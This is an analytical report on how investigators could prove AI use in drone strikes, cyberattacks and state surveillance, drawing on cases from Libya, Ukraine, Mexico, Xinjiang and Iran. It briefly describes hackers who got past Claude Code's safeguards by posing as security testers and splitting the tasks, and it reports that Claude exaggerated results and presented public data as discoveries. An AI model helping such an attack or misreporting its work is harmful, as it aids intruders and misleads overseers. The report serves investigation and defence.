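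Investigators can rule out a programmed route if the drone changed course in response to its target. A drone on a fixed course will not turn towards a bus that arrived after take-off, but one guided by a pilot or targeting software might. If the drone also had no working link to a pilot, targeting software is the only plausible explanation left. Other changes of course are weaker evidence, because a drone that dodges an interceptor may still be flying to coordinates that a person entered.

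Mistakes can also be informative. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A pilot is unlikely to have done that on purpose, so software was probably steering, but the footage does not show who chose the vehicle.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from two sentences in a 548-page UN report. In 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish help, drove Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. A panel of experts was monitoring a UN arms embargo that Turkey and several other countries were breaking. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the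 STM Kargu-2" (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021).

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) explains that the drone can operate autonomously or under manual control and was designed for use against people. The UN experts wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which they called "fire, forget and find".

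Headlines about the first killing by a robot followed, but the experts had not reported one. The word "or" leaves open that drones with human crews, such as the Bayraktar TB2, carried out all the attacks on the retreating soldiers. The second sentence describes how the weapons were programmed, and so only what they could do. The passage gives no date or place for an autonomous attack and identifies nobody who died in one. Even Kallenborn, who is careful elsewhere, leaves out the possibility of crewed drones when he writes that the report alleges a Kargu-2 hunted down the soldiers.

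The sources were also thin. A footnote to the whole section on the course of the fighting lists confidential military sources, reports by the UN mission in Libya, the panel's own continuing analysis, two publications by research institutes and social media commentary. It does not indicate which of these supports the sentence about programming. The panel's table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 as a transfer by Turkey, identified on 27 May 2020. This is evidence that the weapon reached Libya, but not of the mode in which it was used.

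The same experts applied a stricter standard of evidence to other subjects. They would not identify the weapon that killed 17 civilians in Qasr Bin Ghashir, near Tripoli, because the pictures were not sharp enough. They wanted several separate indicators before they reported a ship for smuggling arms. They probably held the Kargu-2 passage to a looser standard because their subject was the embargo, which delivering the drone broke whether or not a human was steering it.

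Turkey denied the claim. İsmail Demir, the head of its defence procurement agency, said that Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and that there was "no possibility" of such an attack, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, which also complained that the sources were anonymous. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, insisted on "a manual operator pressing a button", EurAsian Times reported. Both men had an interest in denying it, but Demir acknowledged that Turkish weapons could use the technology, according to Kallenborn. STM now advertises a swarm system in which each drone can make its own decisions without a central command unit. That weakens any claim that the company would never build an autonomous weapon, but it is not evidence about the software used in Libya in 2020.

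An undamaged Kargu-2 with a readable memory might have shown whether the drone attacked people autonomously. Flight records from the operators might have shown this too, but Turkey had given the panel little or nothing in reply to its questions about arms supplies. The report supports only the conclusion that such an attack may have happened, and nothing published since 2021 supports a much stronger one.

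### Drones recovered in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is far better, because soldiers there regularly recover drones that failed to explode. For most of the war, this evidence showed only limited autonomy. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that AI helped with steps such as recognising and tracking targets, but typically did not find, select and attack them by itself.

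In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists its components, including a Jetson Orin computer, a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive and a downward-pointing laser rangefinder. Ukrainian intelligence said the drone could search for and select targets autonomously. But it also had a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that let a pilot watch its video and fly it manually.

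Much of this equipment has an innocent explanation. The drone could compare the ground below with photographs on the drive, and a rangefinder that points down may help it follow the terrain. *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, published by the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, notes that the drone had only one satellite-navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming made satellite signals unreliable. The computer may therefore have been mainly for navigation. The phone company's records might help show whether a person was involved. A steady upload of data until impact would suggest that somebody was watching, while no connection at all would make a pilot unlikely.

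Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected captured V2Us, reported that seven of them attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. By his account, they apparently detected a group of vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle, and dived. He thought that coloured paint on their wings helped them recognise one another. If the drones changed their plan because of what their cameras picked up, that would be good evidence of autonomy. But someone watching from the ground cannot tell whether the drones or a pilot detected the vehicles, and Long War Journal points out that Ukrainian intelligence did not address swarming. The case shows that the drones carried autonomous functions, but only suggests that they used them.

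The Jetson Orin module that Ukrainian intelligence found in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome, is weaker evidence. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine wrote in August 2026 that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, and a chip alone can't support a much stronger conclusion.

The strongest case is an attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated with the help of Ukrainian officers and forensic experts. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, lists their reasons for thinking the drone was autonomous. The Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The experts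 also found Jetson Orin modules with unencrypted memory, which contained images of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of object the drones were to attack.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, then selected a target on the final stretch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone hit the wall of an apartment building instead of a tank and exploded near people sheltering below. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using autonomous targeting.

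The readable code makes this case much stronger than the V2U case, and the missing antennas make a remote pilot unlikely. A programmed flight is harder to rule out, because a drone using terrain images to reach the station's coordinates could have hit the same wall. The Molniya crashed before it reached a tank, so its flight does not show whether the software had selected one, and none of these accounts mentions a log of any such choice. Somebody had equipped the drones to choose their own targets, and this one was probably doing so, but the published evidence does not prove it.

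The evidence also comes almost entirely from one side in the war. The reporters photographed modules from two other Molniyas, not from the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin, but the photographs don't show what code it ran. Two outside laboratories could do the equivalent of the OPCW's checks on the tear-gas grenades by copying the fatal drone's memory, running the software on test images and seeing whether it attacks without a command. Ukraine has reason to welcome such a procedure, but perhaps also to hesitate, because its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that its own forces are testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently.

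Investigators could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether the attack was a breach. The CCW expert group's definition excludes attacks in which people decide on the specific target and the timing. Russia could argue that its operators chose the petrol station as the target and that the software only found the best place to hit it. A ban limited to weapons that target people might not cover the attack either, since the software was apparently looking for the station's tanks. To prevent this disagreement, a treaty would have to define how closely a human must specify the target.

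### What the clues add up to

Investigators seldom find one decisive clue, so they have to combine several weak ones. The simple calculation below, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how easily they could become overconfident.

Suppose investigators recover one drone from the market. They know that the army flies one autonomous drone for every four piloted ones, so before they open it, the odds that it is autonomous are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Inside, they find an AI chip. Such chips are in 95% of the army's autonomous drones and 50% of its piloted ones, so they are 1.9 times as common in autonomous drones. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 gives 1.9 to 4, so the chip raises the probability only from 20% to about 32%.

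Then they find no control link in the drone. Examiners find no link in 60% of autonomous drones, since the army gives the others one so that an operator can take over. They find none in only 3% of piloted drones, mostly because they sometimes fail to recognise a damaged receiver. This finding is therefore 20 times as common among autonomous drones, and it raises the odds that the drone was autonomous to 38 to 4, a probability of about 90%.

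But the army may also have drones that fly a programmed route and choose nothing. Suppose that they make up a fifth of the fleet, that half of them carry a chip for navigation, and that 90% have no link because they do not need one. The chance of autonomy then falls from 90% to about 54%, although the evidence is exactly the same. The table follows 1,000 imaginary drones through both versions:

| Drones that fit the evidence | Autonomous | Piloted | Programmed route | Chance of autonomy |
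|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without programmed routes: all drones | 200 | 800 | – | 20% |
| With an AI chip | 190 | 400 | – | 32% |
| With a chip and no control link | 114 | 12 | – | 90% |
| With programmed routes: all drones | 200 | 600 | 200 | 20% |
| With an AI chip | 190 | 300 | 100 | 32% |
| With a chip and no control link | 114 | 9 | 90 | 54% |

The absence of a control link is good evidence that no pilot was controlling the weapon. In the first version, this was also evidence of autonomy, because autonomy was the only alternative to a pilot.

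Multiplying the figures also assumes that the clues are independent: within each type of drone, those with a chip are no more likely than the rest to lack a link. A similar assumption about the whole fleet can be badly wrong. Suppose that every drone on a programmed route carries a chip, because it navigates by camera, but only a third of piloted drones do. Half of all the non-autonomous drones still have a chip, as before, but the drones with a chip and the drones without a link are now largely the same ones. Both clues then fit 114 autonomous drones, 6 piloted ones and 180 on programmed routes, so the chance that a drone with both clues is autonomous drops to 38%.

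Counting the same fact twice causes the opposite error, making the evidence seem stronger than it is. In Zaporizhzhia, the experts reported that the drones had no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. A drone without an antenna could hardly have transmitted, so the second observation mainly confirms that the antenna was not lost in the crash. If investigators in the invented case treated radio silence as a new clue, again 20 times as common among autonomous drones, they would raise the first version's 90% to more than 99% without having learned much. Similarly, finding the same chip in six drones from one production batch would not count as six separate clues.

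Evidence that the drone responded to something that happened after take-off would help far more. Suppose a shopkeeper's video shows it turning towards a lorry that entered the market after the drone took off. Suppose also that half of autonomous drones and half of piloted drones would make such a turn, but only 1% of drones on a programmed route would. Even if the investigators start from a 38% chance that the drone was autonomous, the video raises that chance to about 92%.

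## What evidence does AI use leave in computers and online?

A drone attack leaves wreckage, but a cyberattack or a surveillance programme may leave only records. The company that supplied the AI holds some of these records, and the victims, the people who ran the operation and the public may hold others.

| Holder | What they may have | How long it lasts | Who can compel its release |
|---|---|---|---|
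| AI provider | Accounts, payments, requests and outputs | Often weeks, or years for accounts flagged for abuse | Courts and police where the company is based |
| Victim | Malicious code, login and network records | Days to a year or more, depending on the victim's settings | Courts in the victim's country, if the victim will not share it |
| Operator | Servers, model files, contracts, staff | Minutes for a file that someone wants to delete, years for contracts and memories | In practice only the operator's own government, which may be the accused |
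| Public and online platforms | Posts, images and video, with any watermark or origin data | Until someone removes them, though copies may survive | Nobody needs to for public posts; courts can order platforms to identify an account |

Some of these periods are much shorter than the 150 days that Sellström's team took to reach Damascus. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, normally erased a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, could keep conversations that its filters had flagged for up to two years. A court can stop the deletion. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI had to do so until September. The order did not cover business customers whose contracts ruled out any storage.

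Foreign investigators usually have to go through the company's home government. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, lets one member state ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the requesting state prepares a formal request for the data. The procedure is for criminal cases, and only states can use it. Neither China nor Russia has joined the convention.

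### A spying campaign in Claude's logs

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the hackers claimed to be testing defences for a security firm and gave Claude the work in small pieces. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

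The company concluded from the number, speed and pattern of the requests that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At their peak, several requests arrived per second, too fast for a person to type, so a program must have been sending them. But ordinary hacking scripts work just as fast without making any decisions. The division of labour is better evidence of the AI's role. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person needed 5 to 20 minutes.

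People accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the time in those two examples. Anthropic put the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort" but did not define that measure, as a treaty prohibiting "largely autonomous" cyberattacks would have to. People also chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. A ban on autonomous cyberattacks might not have covered this campaign if it copied the CCW expert group's exclusion for attacks in which people decide the target and timing. Later cases may be clearer. In November 2026, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant reported an AI framework that exploited known flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

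The logs also contained false statements, because Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as discoveries. An investigator who read only the conversations might therefore count break-ins that never happened, and would need the victims' records to identify the real ones.

Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report gave no reasons. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, gave some in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that it chose targets China's Ministry of State Security would want. It also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours would also fit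 people elsewhere in the same time zone, such as Taiwan and Singapore. The overlap in servers is potentially much stronger evidence, but the public could not examine it. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted attention, but somebody trying to frame China would also have had that motive.

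Security specialists objected that they could not check the report because it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the tools they left behind. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that without these, other organisations cannot tell whether the same hackers attacked them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often people had intervened or which tasks AI had really speeded up. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. That helps defenders, but it would not help a neutral government decide whether to believe the accusation. After Ghouta, the UN's inspectors sent their samples to laboratories that worked independently of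 one another, whereas Anthropic collected the evidence, analysed it and made the accusation itself.

### Better evidence from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) partly answers these objections. It gives indicators for many of its cases, states how confident Anthropic is in some of its attributions, and cites outside evidence. For example, Anthropic has high confidence that two surveillance units belonged to Iranian security bodies, but only low confidence that a person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer. Microsoft had independently described one Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi.

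In one case, freelancers in Russia used Claude Code from mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. In their design, an onboard model could select targets, including a class called "person", and order the detonation without human approval. They trained the recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded low-level code onto real circuit boards. An investigator with only a wrecked drone has to infer its makers' intentions from its chips and damaged memory, whereas Anthropic had the freelancers' requests to Claude. The company reports no flight, however, and it could not verify the group's claim to have received money from the Russian defence ministry. Writing software for a drone that never attacks does not break a ban on use, but the records would become very useful to investigators if a drone running the same code later killed somebody.

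Provider logs may be even more useful for investigating surveillance, which often involves no attack or other event to investigate. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved. According to Anthropic, the operator asked for the warrant check to be removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. Such a request is direct evidence of purpose, which investigators of a use ban need but seldom get. Anthropic has no record of whom the agency looked up, because the finished system runs on the agency's own computers with other models.

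Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a Chinese case in which the company saw a user linked to the security services have Claude write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", a term that can cover coercive questioning. The guidance shows that the user used AI to select people for repression, but not what the police did to those ten.

In a case from Mexico, outsiders had their own copy of the evidence. Live Science reports that attackers broke into nine government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The Israeli company Gambit Security discovered the break-ins because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, as Schneier relates in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.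 Anthropic could therefore compare its own logs with the copy Gambit had found. The conversations also contain evidence of intent, since the attacker asked for help deleting logs and Claude called the instructions "red flags", according to a transcript quoted by Claims Journal (2026).

Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Live Science describes a small group of attackers, while Expert Insights describes only one. Gambit's figure of 195 million taxpayer records exceeds the country's population of about 130 million, so if it is correct, it must include companies, dead people or duplicates. The agencies' login records could settle much of this, if the agencies kept them and agreed to release them.

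Google has matched a group's requests to Gemini, its AI model, with the group's later attack. The group used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and shortly afterwards sent fraudulent messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). Looking up an address is harmless by itself, and a fraudulent email seldom reveals how the sender found the recipient, but the two records together connect Gemini to the attack.

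### Prompts and keys inside malicious code

Some malicious programs contact a language model while they run. This gives the victim unusually good evidence, because these programs usually contain their prompts and often an access key, the code that identifies a customer to the AI service.

In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found a malicious program that it named LAMEHUG. The program arrived in emails that seemed to come from a ministry official. According to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), it collects information about the computer and steals documents from the user's folders. It gets the commands for this by sending prewritten English instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight Chinese model on the American platform Hugging Face, and runs whatever commands come back. Google Threat Intelligence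 Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reproduces two of these prompts. One is an instruction to write commands that copy office documents and PDFs from three of the user's folders into a single place.

For an investigator, this is close to a written order. It shows that the attackers built AI into the tool and what they wanted it to do. To learn which commands the model produced on a particular day, the investigator would need Hugging Face's logs or the victim's command records. Google thinks the attackers had probably stolen the access keys, in which case the keys would identify another victim rather than the attackers.

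The published prompts contain nothing that points to Russia. CERT-UA linked the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google and MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, both name APT28 without that reservation. Sources that repeat a judgement can leave out its caveats, so in such a case a tribunal should go back to the original evidence.

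Google found another program, PROMPTFLUX, by searching for code that contacted Gemini among the files uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files (Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025)). The program contained a key, a prompt to have Gemini disguise the program from antivirus software, and a function that saved Gemini's replies in a log file. The code was evidence of what its author hoped to build, but the author had switched off the part that would have made the program rewrite itself, and it could not yet break into anything.

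An AI access key in a file is, on its own, weak evidence of malicious use. *LABScon25 Replay* (Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro) describes how the security company SentinelOne searched a year of VirusTotal files and found more than 7,000 that contained such keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The researchers had more success when they searched for prompts and used a language model to judge whether the intent was malicious. That search found MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. It contacts an address that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so somebody probably wrote it before then. There is no sign that anyone used it in an attack, and it may be a demonstration or a tool for testing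 defences (The Hacker News, 2025).

Other programs leave less evidence. HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025, sends Gemini a prompt requesting code, then runs that code in the computer's memory without saving it to disk. If the victim switches the computer off before an expert has copied its memory, the code may be lost for good. The prompt remains in the program, but Google notes that it would look innocent to anyone who did not know where it came from. Network records can also mislead. Akamai, an internet security company, investigated malware whose traffic resembled requests to an AI service and concluded that the resemblance was camouflage.

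### The police app in Xinjiang

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch drew similar evidence from a government app for police in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app connects officers to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a central system that gathers data on residents and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, and Cure53, a German security firm, reverse-engineered it.

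The app's code contained the forms that officers fill in and many of the categories they apply. It listed 36 types of people for special attention and 51 internet tools that the authorities considered suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officers had to look into people who used too much electricity or avoided their own front door. This was strong evidence of what the police wanted to know. But the investigators had only the app, not the central system behind it, so they could not tell from the code how that system chose whom to flag. If surveillance by AI had been banned, the accused government could have argued that the platform only applied fixed rules.

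Human Rights Watch also had to correct what it said about the Chinese company Megvii, which it had named because the app contained code for Megvii's face recognition service. A month later it acknowledged that the code did not work in the app and that Megvii appeared not to have helped build the app. Finding code in an app, like finding an AI chip in a drone, does not show that anyone used it.

Proof that the platform was used came from leaked government papers, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. Without them, the evidence would have covered only the app's design. One of the papers, a bulletin, recorded that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and that the authorities had sent 15,683 of them to "education and training".

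### When no company holds the logs

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in this evidence. A ministry that downloads one and runs it on its own computers sends no requests to a provider, so no provider has logs that a court could demand. Klein told Axios that some users had already moved to open models after Anthropic's safeguards got in their way. Banning the consultant's account did not stop the Malian system, which runs on local models. One Chinese military researcher used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences, including a scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan, and connected it to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could see the work done through Claude, but would have seen nothing if the researcher had used only the second model.

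The gap arises when someone runs a model privately, not simply because the model is open. LAMEHUG used an open-weight model, but on somebody else's servers, which may have kept records of its requests. Even a commercial provider may have a contract with a customer under which it stores no content. Anthropic discovered a platform for biologists that accessed Claude under such an arrangement after an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. A filter can therefore provide a lead even when nobody stores the conversations, but only for requests it detects.

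If the model ran privately, investigators have to rely on evidence from the victims and the operator. A victim may still have the malicious code and its prompts. The operator has to buy computers, employ people who can run the model, and write instructions for them. One Chinese state security bureau used Claude to help write an internal manual on using AI for surveillance. Employees may copy such a manual, and former employees may remember it. Operators also make mistakes. An Iranian hacking group, for example, gave Gemini a script containing the address and encryption key of its own control server.

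Provider logs also give a distorted picture of who misuses AI. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but these are only the users it caught on its own service. More capable and secretive states are less likely to appear in such a collection. An inquiry that asks every AI company for logs and gets nothing has therefore learned very little about whether the accused used AI.

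### Telling AI-made material from the rest

For some proposed bans, such as those on impersonating real people, investigators would have to show that an image, recording or text came from AI. They could try three methods. Some companies build an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, into everything their models produce. Cameras and editing programs can attach signed metadata about a file's origin, known as Content Credentials. Detectors look for statistical patterns that generated material tends to contain.

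A valid watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool made or edited the file, but many tools add none, so a missing watermark is little evidence that AI wasn't used. Content Credentials often disappear when somebody uploads the file to a social network. In most disputed cases, investigators must therefore rely on detectors or the judgement of people looking at the material.

Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on material that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors that had done well on older test sets did far worse on it. Commercial ones did better, but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies of how well people in general can spot AI-made material. Guessing would give 50 per cent:

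| Material | Best commercial detector | People in general |
|---|---|---|
| Video | about 78% | 57% |
| Images | about 82% | 53% |
| Sound | about 89% | 62% |

Both sets of figures predate the newest generators, so detectors may now do worse, unless developers have updated them to keep pace. Even 78 per cent accuracy is too low for sorting evidence from a war. If investigators collect 1,000 videos, of which 50 are fake, and the detector is right about 78 per cent of each kind, it will flag 39 fakes and 209 genuine videos. More than four in five of its warnings will be wrong.

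Detection of AI-written text has improved more. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. By 2025, Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, found that the best commercial detector had error rates close to zero on medium-length and long passages. Investigators would rarely have such passages, because orders and chat messages are short. Knowing that AI had drafted an order also wouldn't help much unless a rule required a human to write it.

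### Forged evidence, and real evidence called fake

An accused government can circulate an AI-made forgery, as somebody did in March 2022 with a video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. It can also dismiss real footage as AI-generated. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend", and it grows as the public learns how good fakes have become. Unreliable detectors also make real images easier to dismiss. In October 2023 a free online tool labelled a photograph of a burned body, which the Israeli government had released, as AI-generated. Hany Farid, a forensic specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the picture and found no sign that it was, but by then many people had shared the tool's result.

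The best available standards for using public online material in legal cases are in the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN human rights office and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center launched in 2020. An investigator who finds a video of the attack on the border-town market should save the whole page, not just the clip, along with its web address, source code, any metadata and the time of collection. The investigator should also compute a hash of the file and record each step so that someone else can repeat it.

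Verification under the Protocol has three parts. The investigator first looks into the source: who posted the video, whether that person could have been in the town, and whether an earlier copy exists. A technical analysis then checks the file for inconsistent metadata and signs of editing. Finally, the investigator compares the content with other evidence, checking whether the minaret, shop signs and shadows fit the alleged place and time, and whether a second video, shot on another phone from the other side of the market, shows the same drone at the same moment. A forger can easily make one convincing clip, but it is much harder to make several that agree with one another, with satellite images and with the damage on the ground.

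This method does not depend on a detector's result, so it should stay useful longer than any particular tool. However, it is slow and works best for events in public places. The Protocol is also voluntary, and it covers material that anyone can find online. It has no procedure for checking an AI company's private logs.

Logs are easy to forge because they are only text and numbers in a database. Hashing a file when it is collected does not prove that its contents were true. A government accused on the basis of a foreign company's logs will point this out, and its objection will be fair if that company is the only source.

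Investigators could use a blind comparison to answer the argument that an AI provider might have invented its records. Suppose that a hacked electricity company recorded every command the intruder ran and the time of each to the second. Investigators could ask the provider for the commands its model wrote for the suspected account, and collect both files before either side had seen the other's. If several hundred commands matched in wording, order and timing, it would be very hard to argue that the provider had invented its file. The match would establish that the model wrote the commands for the attack, but not who used the account.

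## What could investigators prove about AI in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, about 120 of them children. The US military was planning its strikes with the Maven Smart System, targeting software with AI features. No treaty bans such software, so the attack is not even an alleged breach of an AI ban. It is still a useful test of what investigators can prove, because a UN team, several news organisations and the Pentagon have all investigated it. Journalists and weapons experts worked out within weeks whose missiles they were, but nine months later the public still does not know what part the software played.

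### The UN mission's findings

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the government's violence against protesters. On 17 September 2026 the mission published a report that also covers two American strikes. Its members interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Korea Times. The interviews were for the whole report, so probably only some concerned Minab.

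The UN investigators could not enter Iran. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, warned that their findings captured only part of what had happened (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). Iran had supplied 75 documents since January but left nearly three dozen requests unanswered. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the United States did not respond to the mission's requests for information and meetings.

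Even so, the physical evidence was good. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article by the campaigning outlet YAC News that quotes the report, describes seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next door. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. Specialist organisations identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in this war.

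The best-known video, from the Iranian news agency Mehr, shows a missile diving into the naval compound rather than the school. For the strike on the school, experts had to rely partly on pictures of fragments, and Iran had an interest in blaming the United States. But in May the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. His statement is stronger evidence than the fragments because he had strong reasons not to make it.

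Outsiders could also show that the building looked like a school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an early legal analysis, explains that the building had once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016 somebody fenced it off, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. A satellite picture from December 2025 shows people standing in front of it, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

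The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". Two direct hits on one building make a stray missile unlikely, but they do not show what the people who aimed the missiles thought the building was.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team uses the same standard. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports the mission's reasoning that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, had not checked it adequately, and had struck despite knowing of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. Since the United States had told the mission nothing, the claim about the commander must have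 come from another source, which Reuters does not identify.

The Associated Press and Axios mention no finding about AI, and neither does the UN's own news summary, which appears in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission could reach its conclusion without one because an armed force has to do everything feasible to verify a target, whether the mistake began with an analyst or a program. If the mission had been enforcing a ban on a particular use of AI, it would have needed to know what happened inside Centcom, and the American silence would have prevented it from finding out.

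### What Maven may have done

Palantir, an American company, built the decision-support system Maven. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that this reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can also suggest targets, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

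The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role for Claude, citing earlier reports that the model suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference between these accounts matters because a treaty might well permit software that summarises documents but restrict software that proposes whom to attack. Investigators could use Maven's logs to determine which account is correct, but the public has not seen them.

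In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a public dispute at the time, and many critics had already blamed AI for the strike on the school. On 18 March Albergotti published a different explanation from former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They said human analysts had put the compound on a target list that the United States had built over decades, and had then failed to notice the school. AI was mostly used to find unknown or moving targets, so it would have had little to do with a building already on the list.

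Much of this account describes how the military normally works. The compound "would have been" a target selected in advance, and reviewers "would have" looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Their explanation may also conflict with the UN mission's claim about a commander. If officers attacked because of a new report that he was there, this may not have been a routine strike on an old target. Both could still be true, since the report might have moved an old target up the list.

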